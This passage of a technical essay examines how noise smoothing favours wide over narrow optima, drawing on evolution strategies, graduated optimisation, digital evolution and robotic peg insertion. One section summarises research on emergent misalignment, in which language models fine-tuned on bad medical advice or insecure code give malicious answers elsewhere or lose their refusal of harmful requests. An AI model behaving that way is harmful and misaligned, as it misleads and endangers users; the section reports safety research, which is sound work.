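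The effective dimension of a region is the number of directions in which it is narrow compared with σ. Since only those directions lower the smoothed height much, the effective dimension matters more than the number of parameters.

In evolution strategies, if the reward is roughly linear nearby, an update to d weights averaged over n random perturbations is about √(d/n) times as long in useless directions as in the useful one. For 7 billion weights and 30 perturbations, the ratio is about 15,000. *The Evolution Strategies Paradox* (2026) reports a ratio of that size in the fine-tuning of language models, and finds that the sideways movement does little harm as long as it is small enough that curvature does not significantly reduce the reward. *Hyper-ES* (2026) also finds that the update consists mostly of useless directions, but describes the plain method as ineffective and unstable at this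 scale, and confines the search to a small space built from descent directions. How much harm the sideways movement does depends on how sharply the reward curves in the useless directions.

Good solutions can be both robust and common around a set of weights. *Neural Thickets* (2026), by Gan and Isola, finds that random perturbations of a large pretrained model often improve it on a particular task, whereas almost none of the perturbations around a small model do. Selecting the best perturbed copies and combining their answers by vote is competitive with standard training methods. *On Potentiality and Actuality Of Foundation Models* (2026) repeats the search and finds the improved copies where it measures the widest region for the relevant behaviour.

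Dufour, Gardès and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Neural Thickets Without Weight Perturbations*, reproduced the gains but found that the gains do not depend on the geometry of the full weight space. Perturbing a single block of the network recovered much of the improvement. They then froze the model and added a random bias to its output scores, with one offset for each possible next token. This matched or beat perturbing all the weights on most reasoning tasks. The many good solutions among billions of weights may therefore reflect many good solutions in the much smaller space of output scores.

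### Training changes the width

Training affects how wide a basin is. Chen and colleagues trained a small GPT-2-type language model on the smoothed loss, adding fresh noise with σ = 0.01 to the weights at each step, and compared it with one trained with AdamW, a standard optimiser. The table gives each model's prediction loss on ordinary text, where lower is better, after adding noise to the finished weights.

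| Noise per weight | 0 | 0.01 | 0.02 | 0.035 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 3.05 | 3.13 | 3.68 | 7.41 |
| Training with noise | 3.11 | 3.13 | 3.19 | 3.52 |

Without noise, the ordinary model is slightly better. At 0.01, the noise level used in training, the two perform equally, so the second model has no advantage on the average it was trained to optimize. It is better only under stronger noise, where its advantage is large.

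Studies disagree about whether longer pre-training widens the basin. Chen and colleagues saw it widen as pre-training went on, but *Overtrained Language Models Are Harder to Fine-Tune* (2025) reports that the damage from noise of a fixed size increased steadily with the amount of pre-training text. *How Does Local Landscape Geometry Evolve in Language Model Pre-Training?* (2026) finds that small batches, which use few examples per update, lead to wider basins and large batches to deeper ones.

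### Narrow in subject matter

Emergent misalignment occurs when fine-tuning a language model on harmful examples from a single field, such as bad medical advice, makes it give malicious answers on unrelated topics. In *Emergent Misalignment Is Easy, Narrow Misalignment Is Hard*, Soligo, Turner and colleagues (2026) asked why models do not learn only the task in the data. In their paper, "narrow" refers to subject matter, so a narrowly misaligned model gives bad medical advice but otherwise behaves normally. They tested whether such a solution is also narrow in parameter space.

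After ordinary fine-tuning on 6,000 examples of bad medical advice, the model gave bad advice on about 60% of medical questions and misaligned answers to about 40% of general ones. To restrict the damage to medicine, researchers added a penalty on the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence between the fine-tuned model and the original on questions from other fields. KL divergence measures how much two probability distributions differ. The model trained with this penalty gave bad medical advice up to 65% of the time and no misaligned answers to the general test questions.

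In both cases, the training changed only a small add-on at one layer of the network. They tried three kinds of add-on, the simplest being a single vector. To test stability, they replaced the learned parameters x with

√(1 − ε²) x + εy

where y is random and perpendicular to x, and ε sets the amount of noise. They then measured the loss on the bad medical advice. For all three kinds, the loss of the restricted solution rose faster with ε than that of the general one. In this case, then, the solution that was narrower in subject matter was also less tolerant of noise in its parameters.

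The size of the difference depends on the choice of scale. If y has the same length as x, the formula rotates x without changing its length, so the noise is proportional to the size of the solution. The restricted solutions typically needed larger parameters to work best, so the same ε moved them further in absolute terms. With the same σ for both, the gap would be smaller, but these measurements do not show how much of it would remain.

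The general solution also had the lower training loss without any noise. Optimising the raw objective would therefore also favour it, so smoothing did not discard a better solution for being narrow. When Soligo and colleagues removed the penalty and continued training from the restricted solution, the model became generally misaligned again. In *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) varied the learning schedule to try to reach alternative solutions, but found no strong runs that were better aligned overall at a similar or lower training loss.

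Soligo and colleagues describe emergent misalignment as robust because it also appears with their new datasets. *An Emergent Mirage* (2026) finds it brittle. Small properties of the training data had large effects, and differences in response length explained most of an apparently rapid return to good behaviour. The stability result might therefore not hold for other datasets.

To study emergent misalignment, Chen and colleagues started from the original, well-behaved Qwen2.5-7B and moved its weights along two gradients, one from training on code with hidden security flaws and one from training on secure code. The model kept its general knowledge equally far along both, but its refusal of harmful requests failed after a much shorter distance along the flawed-code gradient. That distance is the width of the safe region in one direction, whereas Soligo and colleagues measured the width of the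 misaligned solutions under random noise.

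## When the best solution is a narrow peak

Smoothing can lead an optimiser past the best available solution. The argument has four steps:

1. The highest value of the raw objective f lies in a narrow peak.
2. Elsewhere there is a wider region whose values are lower but still good.
3. The optimiser ranks points by the smoothed objective f_σ.
4. If σ is large enough compared with the peak's width, f_σ is higher in the wider region, so the optimiser chooses a point there.

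The last step follows from the shrinkage formula. Whether the first two hold depends on the problem. The third is only roughly true of real algorithms, which climb from wherever they start and never compare all points.

### The hill against the peak

The table gives the smoothed heights of the hill and the peak in the one-dimensional landscape, leaving out the pit.

| σ | Hill at x = −10 | Peak at x = 10 |
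|---|---|---|
| 0 | 6.00 | 10.00 |
| 0.05 | 6.00 | 8.94 |
| 0.1 | 5.99 | 7.07 |
| 0.2 | 5.97 | 4.47 |
| 0.5 | 5.82 | 1.96 |
| 1 | 5.37 | 0.995 |

Under f_σ, the hilltop scores higher than the narrow peak once σ exceeds about 0.134, which is only slightly larger than the peak's width. At σ = 1, an optimiser that finds the global maximum of f_σ therefore returns the hilltop. Without noise, the hilltop has a value of 6, while the peak that the optimiser missed has a value of 10.

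In more dimensions, much less noise is enough for the hill to overtake the peak. For round bumps with the same heights and widths, this happens at σ = 0.033 in ten dimensions, 0.010 in a hundred and 0.0032 in a thousand. The last figure is about a thirtieth of the peak's width.

Smoothing also helps an algorithm that only climbs locally to find the peak, because it makes the peak wider as well as lower. In one dimension, the slope of the raw peak exceeds 0.01 only within about 0.5 of its centre. After smoothing with σ = 1, the slope exceeds 0.01 within about 3.4 of the centre. A climb that starts at x = 7 therefore reaches the peak on the smoothed objective, but on the raw objective it starts on practically flat ground.

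This help depends on the peak standing alone. The steepest slope of a Gaussian bump is about 0.61 times its height divided by its width. Smoothing at σ = 1 reduces the peak's steepest slope from 61 to 0.60. Much of the smoothed hill's flank is steeper than this, with a maximum slope of 1.46. If the peak stood on the steepest part of the flank, it would no longer be a local optimum after smoothing, and a search that began exactly at its top would move away towards the hilltop.

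### Evolution strategies on five small landscapes

Lehman, Chen and colleagues (2018), in *ES Is More Than Just a Traditional Finite-Difference Approximator*, tested how strongly this preference for width affects a real algorithm. They compared two methods on five two-dimensional landscapes. The first was the evolution strategy of Salimans and colleagues, which moves the centre of a Gaussian cloud of fixed size. The second was finite differences, which estimates the slope at a single point from tiny changes in each coordinate and therefore climbs the raw objective.

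| Landscape | Evolution strategy, large σ | Evolution strategy, small σ | Finite differences |
|---|---|---|---|
| Narrowing Path | Stalls where the path narrows (σ = 0.12) | Gets further along | Follows the whole path |
| Fleeting Peaks | Reaches the best region (σ = 0.16) | Sticks on the last small peak (σ = 0.048) or the first (σ = 0.002) | Sticks on a small peak |
| Donut | Centre settles in the hole (σ = 0.16) | Keeps out of the hole (σ = 0.04), or sits on its edge (σ = 0.002) | Sits on the edge |
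| Gradient Gap | Crosses the gap (σ = 0.18) | Stops at the gap | Stops at the gap |
| Gradient Cliff | Stays on high ground | Stays on high ground | Stays on high ground |

The Narrowing Path behaves as the argument predicts. Its reward rises along a ridge that gets thinner as it climbs. With a large σ, more of the cloud falls off the sides as the search advances, until going further would lower the average reward. Lehman and colleagues point out that users of the method, who often want a single high-value policy, will not discover the better solutions further along.

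A simple model shows where such a search stops. Suppose that at some point the ridge has height h and a Gaussian cross-section of width w. Noise across the ridge lowers the average there to

h · w / √(w² + σ²)

If the ridge narrows by 1%, this average falls by about σ²/(w² + σ²) percent. The drop is close to zero when the ridge is much wider than σ, half a percent when w = σ, and nearly a full percent when the ridge is much thinner than σ. The search advances as long as the ridge's rising height adds more to the average than narrowing takes away. It stops where the two effects balance, no matter how much higher the reward is further along. If the ridge is equally thin in k directions, each 1% of narrowing lowers the average k times as much, so in a large parameter space the search can stop while the ridge is still wider than the noise.

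Fleeting Peaks shows why people accept this risk. The reward again rises to the right, but a series of small local peaks interrupts the climb. These peaks contribute little to the average reward over a wide cloud, so the cloud moves past them. At σ = 0.048, the search jumps from one small peak to the next until it gets stuck on the last.

In the Gradient Gap, a strip with no reward and no slope separates the starting area from higher ground. A wide cloud has samples on the far side, and their higher reward draws the algorithm across. The Gradient Cliff has the same strip but no higher ground beyond it, so the algorithm stays where it is. Lehman and colleagues also gave finite differences momentum, a common device that keeps a search moving in its recent direction. With enough momentum, the search crossed the gap, but it also ran into the region with no reward in the Gradient Cliff, because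 momentum, unlike the samples, carries no information about what lies ahead.

The Donut fails differently. Its reward is a broad Gaussian hill whose top is cut out and set to zero. At σ = 0.16, most samples around the centre of the hole land on the high ground surrounding it, so the centre has the best average reward even though its own reward is the lowest possible. Deploying the centre without noise therefore gives zero reward.

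No setting did best on all five landscapes. Lehman and colleagues leave open whether real problems more often resemble Fleeting Peaks or the Narrowing Path.

### A walking robot

They then looked for the same preference in a larger problem, where a neural network with about 167,000 weights makes a simulated humanoid robot walk. They compared three training methods. The evolution strategy added noise with σ = 0.02 to every weight. A genetic algorithm mutated whole networks and kept the best 5% of each generation. Trust region policy optimisation (TRPO), a policy gradient method, changed the weights by following an estimated slope and never perturbed them at random.

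To compare networks that performed similarly, Lehman and colleagues took ten independent networks per method, each scoring about 6,000, the usual standard for a competent gait. They averaged each network's reward over 1,000 trials, then made 1,000 perturbed copies of it and averaged each copy's reward over 100 trials. The robustness score is the median reward of the copies divided by the reward of the original, so a score of 0.5 means that a typical copy earns half the original's reward.

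At σ = 0.02, the evolution strategy's networks were significantly more robust than those from either other method (p < 0.01). The genetic algorithm's networks were still less robust when Lehman and colleagues perturbed them with σ = 0.00224, the noise level used to train them. The genetic algorithm needed this smaller noise because larger mutations too rarely preserved a network's performance. TRPO's networks were also more robust than the genetic algorithm's, so methods other than deliberate weight noise can also affect the width of the peak.

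This is good evidence for the third step of the argument, that the algorithm moves toward wide solutions, although differences in the scale of the weights may explain part of the gap. It doesn't support the first step, because all the networks scored about the same and nobody identified a better, narrower solution that the evolution strategy had missed.

### A quadrotor that leaves its optimum

The planar quadrotor experiment by Wang and colleagues comes closer to demonstrating a loss, because they started training at a solution they already knew was good. The simulated aircraft moves in a vertical plane and has two propellers, which must push equally hard or it tips over. In their model, a thrust difference of 0.1, about 2% of what each propeller needs to hover, rotates the aircraft about 14 degrees within a second unless the controller corrects it. The reward as a function of the controller's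 parameters has a spike at the optimum.

Wang and colleagues computed the best setting of the linear controller's 14 parameters with the linear-quadratic regulator, a standard method of control theory. They then trained the controller from that setting by policy gradient, with noise of σ = 0.1 on the thrusts. The reward fell sharply after one epoch, a single round of updating, and never recovered during the 50-epoch run. They attribute this to the noise filtering out the spike, so that the smoothed objective does not keep the search there.

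Details of the run suggest that other causes contributed. Wang and colleagues normalised all gradients and used a step size of 0.001, so every update moved the parameters by the same distance, even at an optimum where the true slope is zero. The first step would have left the spike with or without smoothing. But 50 steps cover at most 0.05, while the controller's gains range from about 2 to 14. The reward stayed low even though the parameters had barely moved, which supports the claim that the spike is extremely narrow.

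Wang and colleagues plot a single curve of total reward, so we can't tell whether the noisy average fell or only the reward of the noiseless controller. A search that climbs f_σ successfully should raise the noisy average, even as it lowers the noiseless controller's reward. If the curve includes the noise, then the search was failing to raise its smoothed objective, and the small batches of 16 runs or the fixed step length would be more likely causes. Repeating the run at several noise levels and plotting both rewards would resolve much of this uncertainty.

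Two other tasks in the same paper had good solutions in broad regions. For a double pendulum, Wang and colleagues again started with a controller close to a working one, but it did not yet keep the pendulum upright. After 50 epochs of training it did, and the reward around its actions was smooth.

The hopper, the one-legged robot that learned to stand only at the two middle noise levels, started in a very jagged part of the landscape. After 100 epochs, the region around the successful policy was smooth even without exploration noise. Smoothing had led the search to a broad solution that also worked without noise.

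### Starting with a large σ and shrinking it

An obvious reply is that σ need not stay fixed: the continuation methods described earlier, also called graduated optimisation, shrink it during the search.

Continuation works on the four-peaked function of Starnes and colleagues. As σ falls, the single smoothed peak splits in two, and following either one leads to one of the two tallest peaks. Starnes and colleagues note more generally that an optimum created by smoothing between two sharp ones disappears as σ goes to zero.

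The method fails on the landscape in the running example. At σ = 1 the best smoothed point is the hilltop, and if we ignore the pit, the hilltop remains a local optimum at every smaller σ. When σ falls below 0.134, the global optimum jumps to the peak 20 units away. A search that follows the hilltop as σ shrinks to 0 ends with a reward of 6.

Hazan, Levy and Shalev-Shwartz (2015), in *On Graduated Optimization for Stochastic Non-Convex Problems*, state conditions that rule out such jumps. They average uniformly over a ball of radius δ instead of using Gaussian noise, and they call a function that meets the conditions "σ-nice". Their σ measures curvature and has nothing to do with the noise, so call it κ. Turned upside down, for maximisation, the conditions are:

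- Centring: for every radius δ, and for every best point of the average at that radius, the average at radius δ/2 has a best point no more than δ/2 away.
- Local curvature: within a distance 3δ of its best point, the averaged function curves downwards in every direction, with curvature at least κ.

The algorithm starts with an averaging radius δ equal to half the diameter of the search region. It climbs the averaged function with noisy gradient steps until it is within δ/4 of that function's best point, then halves the radius to δ/2. By the centring condition, the new best point is at most δ/2 from the old one, so it is at most 3δ/4 from the search's current position. The search stays within that distance, where the curvature condition guarantees that there is no other local optimum.

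Repeating this brings the search within ε of the global optimum with high probability. Apart from logarithmic factors, the number of steps grows as 1/(κ²ε²). If the algorithm can measure only the value of f, not its slope, the number grows as d²/(κ²ε⁴).

The centring condition is strict. As the radius halves repeatedly from δ, the best smoothed point can move by at most δ/2 at the first halving, δ/4 at the next, and so on, for a total of at most δ. The global optimum must therefore lie within δ of the best smoothed point at every radius δ. In the running example, the hilltop has the best average at a radius of 0.3 and the peak has the best average at 0.15, so the best smoothed point moves by 20 when the condition allows at most 0.15.

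Later papers loosen the conditions. *Stochastic Variance Reduction Gradient for a Non-convex Problem Using Graduated Optimization* (2017) argues that the conditions are so strong that they limit where the method applies, and allows the radius to shrink by less than half at each stage. *Using Stochastic Gradient Descent to Smooth Nonconvex Functions* (2023) replaces the curvature condition with a weaker one that permits some non-convexity as long as there is only one stationary point, where the slope is zero. Neither change helps a search on the hill reach the peak, because the best point jumps from the hill to the peak at one noise level, and shrinking the noise more slowly does not shorten the jump.

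Hazan and colleagues also tested the method on a small neural network trained to recognise handwritten digits in images reduced to 10 by 10 pixels. Ordinary stochastic gradient descent often stalled in a narrow valley of the loss. They plotted the loss from such a point along two directions, one of which led to the best weights they had found. At δ = 3 the valley was still visible, but the smoothed slope led slightly out of it. At δ = 7 the valley had disappeared and the slope led towards the better weights. A perturbation of length 7 spread over roughly 3,300 weights is about 0.12 per weight.

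They then trained from a stalled point with the radius fixed at 1, 3, 5 or 7. The larger radii made faster progress but ended with higher errors, as expected if heavy smoothing shifts the optimum. The full method, which started at 7 and shrank the radius, did much better than ordinary training. So smoothing can help a search out of a bad narrow valley, but we can't tell whether the method missed a good one, because nobody knew the best possible weights for this network.

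Another version of the reply lets the algorithm learn σ. At a strict peak of f_σ, less noise always gives a higher average, which Wang and colleagues derive from the heat equation. An algorithm that can adjust its own noise will therefore reduce it on whichever peak it occupies. On the hill, this raises the average from 5.37 towards 6 without moving the search closer to 10.

Restarting from many points is more promising, if the final comparison uses the raw objective. If the starting points are spread evenly between −20 and 20, about one in six is close enough to the peak for its slope to be detectable at σ = 1. Shrinking σ from there leads to the top of the peak, and comparing the raw values, 10 and 6, identifies the right answer. In ten dimensions, however, the same peak has a smoothed height of only about 10⁻⁹ at σ = 1, so it would probably be undetectable even from a nearby starting point.

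Noisy rewards also limit how far σ can shrink. Lehman and colleagues say that the humanoid task practically requires a fairly large σ, because chance variation between trials would otherwise hide the effect of a perturbation. The gradient formula divides by σ, so a smaller σ magnifies errors in the measured reward. Halving σ requires about four times as many trials to keep the error in the gradient estimate the same.

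### Survival of the flattest

Biologists call the same competition between height and width "survival of the flattest". Each point in the landscape is a genotype, the full set of an organism's genetic instructions, and the height at that point is the genotype's replication rate. Mutations are the random displacements. When they are frequent, a lineage's growth depends on the replication rates of both the original genotype and its mutated offspring.

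Wilke and Adami (2003), in *Evolution of mutational robustness*, explain this with two strains whose mutations are either harmless or lethal. A strain's growth rate is its replication speed multiplied by the fraction of its offspring that survive. They take that fraction to be exp(−αμ), where μ is the mutation rate and α measures how vulnerable the strain is to mutation. The faster strain replicates 10% more quickly but has α = 0.4, and the slower one has α = 0.2. The slower strain wins once

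exp(0.2μ) > 1.1

which happens at μ ≈ 0.48. This threshold has the same role as σ = 0.134 in the contest between the hill and the peak.

Wilke, Adami and three colleagues tested the prediction with digital organisms, small computer programs that copy themselves with errors and compete for processing time. They evolved two populations from each of 40 ancestors for 1,000 generations, one at a low mutation rate and one at four times that rate. They picked the 12 pairs with the largest differences in replication speed. When there were no mutations, the strain from the low mutation rate replicated at least 50% faster than its partner in all 12 pairs, and more than ten times as fast in two.

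They let the strains in each pair compete directly at various mutation rates. In all 12 pairs, the faster strain won at low rates and died out at high ones. Measurements of each strain's average replication rate, with its mutants included, predicted the mutation rate at which the outcome would change. In one pair, that rate was about 1.25 mutations per genome. In a Caltech press release, Wilke described the result as a trade of "replication speed for robustness against mutations and vice versa".

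In *Validating viral quasispecies with digital organisms*, Comas, Moya and González-Candelas (2005) repeated the competitions and confirmed the switch under the original conditions. They also found that the threshold depended on the priorities that the software gives organisms at the start. The original experiment had used one fixed set of priorities for each pair. When each run used new random priorities, the average threshold at the original population size rose from about 1.4 to 2.0 mutations per genome, and one of the 12 pairs no longer showed a clear pattern. RNA viruses usually have about one mutation per genome or fewer, so Comas and colleagues doubt that the result applies to them.

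Evidence from other systems is mixed. In 2003, Wilke and Adami knew of no clear experimental case in viruses. *Fluctuating environments select for short-term phenotypic variation leading to long-term exploration* reports that researchers later extended the digital experiments to phages (viruses that infect bacteria). *Self-replicating artificial neural networks give rise to universal evolutionary dynamics* describes neural networks that copy themselves at a high mutation rate. Over time, fewer of their possible mutations were lethal and more were neutral or only slightly harmful, as would happen if the networks had moved into flatter regions.

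*Evolution of Functional Diversification within Quasispecies*, by contrast, reports competitions between simulated populations on steep and flat peaks with similar overall replication rates. The steep populations won every contest but one, in which the mutation rate was very close to the level at which the steep population could no longer preserve its genetic information. Even under constant mutation, then, the flat population wins only if the mutation rate is high enough to remove the steep population's advantage.

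### When the noise is real

The digital organisms did better on the flat peak because they kept mutating, and a genotype that replicates quickly gains little if most of its offspring can't. Smoothing did not cause a mistake in this case, because a strain's survival depended on the average replication rate across its mutants.

The same objection applies to the hill and the peak. If a factory makes parts with random errors of σ = 1, the hill averages 5.37 and the peak 0.995, so the hill is the right choice.

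This resolves the question only when the noise in use matches the noise in training. Suppose that the real errors have a standard deviation of 0.05, but the optimiser uses σ = 1 to make the search easier. The peak would average 8.94 and the hill 6.00, but the optimiser would still choose the hill. In this landscape, smoothing causes a loss whenever the training noise is above 0.134 and the real noise is below it. Ending the search at the real σ, as Singh and colleagues do, avoids this problem, although a search that begins with more noise can still end on the wrong hill.

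The real noise must also act on the same quantities as the training noise. A computer reproduces the weights of a walking robot's network almost exactly, so robustness to noise in the weights is useful mainly if it also makes the robot robust to variation in the ground, the motors and the sensors. Lehman and colleagues consider this possible but did not test it. They also suggest that a network that tolerates small changes to its weights may need fewer bits to store them. Rounding the weights to save bits does add real noise to them, but an engineer can keep more digits if the best solution needs them.

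## Tasks that only a precise solution satisfies

Smoothing can discard the best solution only if that solution is narrow. For most of the trained controllers described so far, there was no sign that the search had missed a better, narrower solution. Some tasks seem to guarantee a narrow solution because almost any deviation from the right answer counts as failure. The usual examples are tasks that require exact answers, tight physical fits or responses to rare conditions, and their solutions are narrow in different ways.

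### What makes a task precise

A 128-bit encryption key is one of about 3.4 × 10³⁸ possibilities, and a guess with 127 correct bits fails to decrypt the data. Randomly flipping bits has an effect similar to that of Gaussian noise, which does not apply to a string of bits. If each bit flips with a probability of 1%, the whole key stays correct 28% of the time. At 5%, it stays correct about once in 700 attempts.

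Proofs and computer programs are nearly as strict. One invalid step ruins a proof, and one wrong character can make a program fail its tests. But a theorem can have many different proofs, many different programs can pass the same tests, and renaming a variable throughout a program doesn't change what it does. The set of correct programs is therefore broad under some edits and very narrow under others.

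Physical tolerances limit how far a continuous quantity, such as position, can vary. A peg with 0.02 mm of clearance enters its hole only if its position is accurate to within a fraction of a hair's width, and usually only if its angle is accurate too.

A response to a rare condition need not be exact. Suppose a controller should switch to a backup sensor when its main sensor fails, which happens in one run out of 10,000, and that switching earns 10 extra points in such a run. This rule raises the average reward by only 0.001. If rewards vary between runs with a standard deviation of 1, it takes more than a million runs to measure that difference. The rarity of the failure therefore makes the rule hard for a search to detect, even if a wide range of parameter values would implement it.

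Smoothing adds a separate difficulty if the controller needs finely tuned weights to detect the failure. Once noise in those weights worsens performance in ordinary runs by more than 0.001, a controller without the rule scores better on the smoothed objective. Conditional behaviour can be more sensitive to such noise, as it was in the language model that Soligo and colleagues trained to give bad advice only on medicine, but that result does not show that it generally is.

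### Exact answers from rough parameters

A policy can produce an exact answer without having exact parameters. For example, a program could store one number for each of the key's 128 bits, and output 1 if the number is positive and 0 if it is negative. If each number starts 3 units from zero on the correct side, the program still outputs the whole key 84% of the time after Gaussian noise with σ = 1 is added to every number. At 5 units, it does so 99.996% of the time.

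The correct settings form a cone that extends to infinity, like the one Mohapatra and colleagues analysed, so smoothing cannot erase it. The optimiser can bring the average reward arbitrarily close to perfect by moving the numbers further from zero.

The solution is robust once found, but finding the cone by sampling is practically impossible. If all the numbers start at zero, noise produces a random key, and the average reward is 2⁻¹²⁸. The slope towards the right answer exists, but no realistic number of samples would reveal it.

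Partial feedback would make the search easy, even though the target would be just as exact. If the lock reported how many bits were correct, one could flip each bit in turn, keep the flips that raised the count, and open the lock in about 128 attempts.

### A peg in a hole, with and without feedback

Physical tasks allow feedback both during the search for a policy and while the policy acts. An open-loop controller carries out a fixed plan without observing the results, while a closed-loop controller measures and corrects its error as it acts.

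Suppose a robot must place a round peg within a distance c of the centre of a hole, and its estimate of the hole's position has a Gaussian error of s in each horizontal direction. An open-loop controller moves to the estimated position and pushes down. It succeeds with probability

1 − exp(−c²/2s²)

With c = 0.02 mm and s = 1 mm, it succeeds about once in 5,000 attempts. (This treats the clearance as the largest permissible sideways error. If the clearance is the difference between the two diameters, the permissible error is half as large and success is about four times rarer.)

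If the robot repeatedly measures the peg's offset from the hole and corrects a fraction g of it, each correction multiplies the remaining error by 1 − g. Starting 1 mm away, a robot with g = 0.5 is within 0.02 mm after six corrections. With g above 1, the peg overshoots, but the error still shrinks as long as g is below 2.

The table compares the two controllers at four clearances. The open-loop column assumes a random position error with s = 1 mm, and the other columns assume an initial offset of exactly 1 mm and perfect measurements.

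| Clearance c | Open-loop success | Corrections needed at g = 0.5 | Values of g that work within ten corrections |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 mm | 86% | 0 | −0.07 to 2.07 |
| 0.5 mm | 12% | 1 | 0.07 to 1.93 |
| 0.1 mm | 0.5% | 4 | 0.21 to 1.79 |
| 0.02 mm | 0.02% | 6 | 0.32 to 1.68 |

Only the open-loop robot needs a precise policy, although both robots need the same precise outcome. Reducing the clearance a hundredfold makes open-loop success about 4,000 times rarer but narrows the range of workable gains by only about a third. If g has a mean of 1 and Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 0.2, the closed-loop robot still succeeds more than 99.9% of the time at the smallest clearance. An open-loop robot that knows the hole's position perfectly, but has noise of 0.2 mm in its programmed target, succeeds 0.5% of the time.

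The precision has to come from somewhere, and in the closed-loop robot it comes from the measurements. If the sensor always reads 0.05 mm too far to the left, the peg settles 0.05 mm off centre and never enters. Random measurement errors do less harm because the robot can average them out. If each measurement has a standard deviation of s, the peg's final error has a standard deviation of

s · √(g/(2 − g))

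in each direction. With s = 0.02 mm and g = 0.5, the peg is within tolerance 78% of the time. With g = 0.1, it is within tolerance more than 99.9% of the time, but it takes about 60 corrections to remove almost all of the initial millimetre.

### How real robots insert pegs

Few robots can measure a hole's position to within 0.02 mm. *SI-Diff* (2026), a paper on learning to search for a hole and insert a peg, notes that position or velocity control alone is insufficient when the clearance is about as small as the robot's positioning error. The robot can get the missing precision from contact, because the rim of the hole pushes on a misplaced peg and the force contains information about which way to move.

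Contact can also correct the error mechanically. A compliant arm yields like a spring when pushed. If the peg is 1 mm off and the arm's stiffness is 10 newtons per millimetre, the side of the hole has to push with 10 newtons to centre it, and the peg may jam. At 0.5 newtons per millimetre, half a newton is enough. *Robust Peg-in-Hole Assembly under Uncertainties via Compliant and Interactive Contact-Rich Manipulation* (2025) describes a system that uses touch to locate the hole and compliance to insert the peg in an open loop, without visual feedback. Some attempts failed because contact forces broke the robot's grip or friction made the peg slip.

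In *Learning Reflexive Behavior for Contact-Rich Manipulation*, Nguyen, Kim and Lee (2026) trained a "reflex" policy that learns when a robot should yield and adjusts its joint targets 50 times a second. The policy receives only the commands and the last half second of joint and hand positions, without force measurements. They trained it in simulation against three artificial constraints: a spring, a plane and a rail that leaves only one direction free. The reward penalised forces above a threshold and moved the target position back whenever reaching the commanded position would have required too much force.

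Their box-lifting experiment shows how large an error such a policy can tolerate. Two robot hands had to lift a 1 kg box while following commands to move to positions they could not physically reach, 7.5 to 17.5 cm inside its sides. The reflex policy lifted the box at all five depths tested. In simulation, it kept the contact force at or below its 2-newton threshold, but the real robot had no force sensors to confirm this. A conventional controller pushed harder as the error grew, and at 17.5 cm the arms vibrated strongly and the lift failed.

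Inserting a peg with 0.02 mm of clearance was harder. The reflex raised the success rate on the real robot from at most 22% to between 36% and 58%, and more than halved the average estimated contact force. Compliance made the task much more tolerant of errors, but the robot still failed often.

In *InsertAnything*, Ma, Meng and colleagues (2026) added three-dimensional force sensors at the fingertips. Their policy learned in simulation to correct its movements when the estimated hole position was wrong. The simulated pegs had five shapes and clearances of 2, 0.5, 0.1 and 0.02 mm. A single policy trained only on a simulated hexagonal peg succeeded in 95.0% of attempts across eight real tasks it had never encountered. This figure isn't comparable with the success rates of Nguyen and colleagues, because the robots, parts and tests differed.

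During training, the policies chose their movements with random noise, which smoothed the objective. The real robot used the mean movement. The policies still inserted pegs at the 0.02 mm clearance. A likely reason is that each movement is small and later movements can correct it, so noise in one movement does not determine whether the peg enters.

### When feedback cannot help

Feedback makes a precise outcome easier only if the policy receives the relevant information in time to act on it. Someone who throws a dart can't correct its path after letting go. A robot with a biased camera and no sense of touch receives feedback that leads it to the wrong place.

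An irreversible step has the same effect. A robot can move a peg around a hole until it fits, but if it drills the hole 1 mm off, it cannot put the material back. Trying keys is also irreversible if the lock erases its contents after ten wrong ones. Even peg insertion can become irreversible if the peg jams or breaks the robot's grip.

Unstable systems leave less room for error because deviations grow between corrections. The quadrotor studied by Wang and colleagues had a feedback controller, but its reward still had a spike at the best parameters, so feedback does not guarantee a broad optimum.

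All-or-nothing rewards cause trouble earlier in training. If the reward is 1 for complete success and 0 for everything else, a policy that never succeeds produces no signal for improvement, even if a robust closed-loop policy exists. If a policy succeeds once in 10,000 attempts and the algorithm makes 16 attempts per update, about one update in 600 includes a success.

### Hedging and partial credit

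An optimiser that averages over noise may abandon the precise solution to a task for a compromise. Suppose inserting the peg earns 10 points and putting it back in its tray earns 1. An open-loop robot should attempt the insertion only if it succeeds more than 10% of the time. For a clearance of 0.02 mm, that requires position noise below about 0.044 mm. With more noise, putting the peg away earns more on average.

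With two acceptable holes, the smoothed objective can favor a point that is worse than either. If the holes are 1 mm apart and the reward around each is a narrow Gaussian bump, the smoothed bumps merge into one peak once σ reaches about 0.5 mm. That peak is exactly halfway between the holes, where the peg enters neither. Aiming there is a sensible hedge if the noise is real, but without noise it always fails, as in the Donut landscape.

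Partial credit gives the search a slope to follow, but it can lead to the wrong behaviour. Existing assembly methods often reward the robot for moving several points on the peg closer to their final positions. Ma and colleagues point out that this encourages the robot to push down before it has aligned the peg. If the clearance is tight, the peg then presses on the rim of the hole, where it is lower than when it started but no closer to going in.

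Their remedy is to make the reward for moving down depend on alignment. They multiply it by exp(−κd), where d is the horizontal error and κ is a positive constant, and for non-circular pegs they withhold it until the peg is within a set angle of the right orientation. The rewards for horizontal position and rotation remain active throughout. The robot also earns bonuses when the peg enters the hole, gets halfway down and reaches the required depth. The final target is as narrow as before, but the rewards now lead the robot to align the peg before lowering it.

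### Training language models on the best samples

Machine learning has a related problem without Gaussian noise. A language model's answers vary from sample to sample, and reinforcement learning usually maximises their average reward. *Tail-Likelihood Reinforcement Learning* (Ramasubramanian, Arora and colleagues, 2026) shows that such training can make a model converge on a safe, mediocre answer and stop producing the rare excellent ones.

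Their alternative, TailRL, considers every possible reward threshold τ between 0 and 1. Let p(τ) be the probability that a sampled answer earns more than τ. The ordinary expected reward is the area under this curve:

∫₀¹ p(τ) dτ

TailRL maximises the area under its logarithm:

∫₀¹ log p(τ) dτ

The slope of log p is the slope of p divided by p. A threshold that 1% of answers exceed therefore has 100 times as much influence on the gradient as it has on the gradient of the expected reward. The resulting gradient also equals the sum of the gradients for the best of k samples, each weighted by 1/k, over k = 1, 2, 3 and so on. TailRL thus improves the best answer among many without the user having to choose how many to draw.

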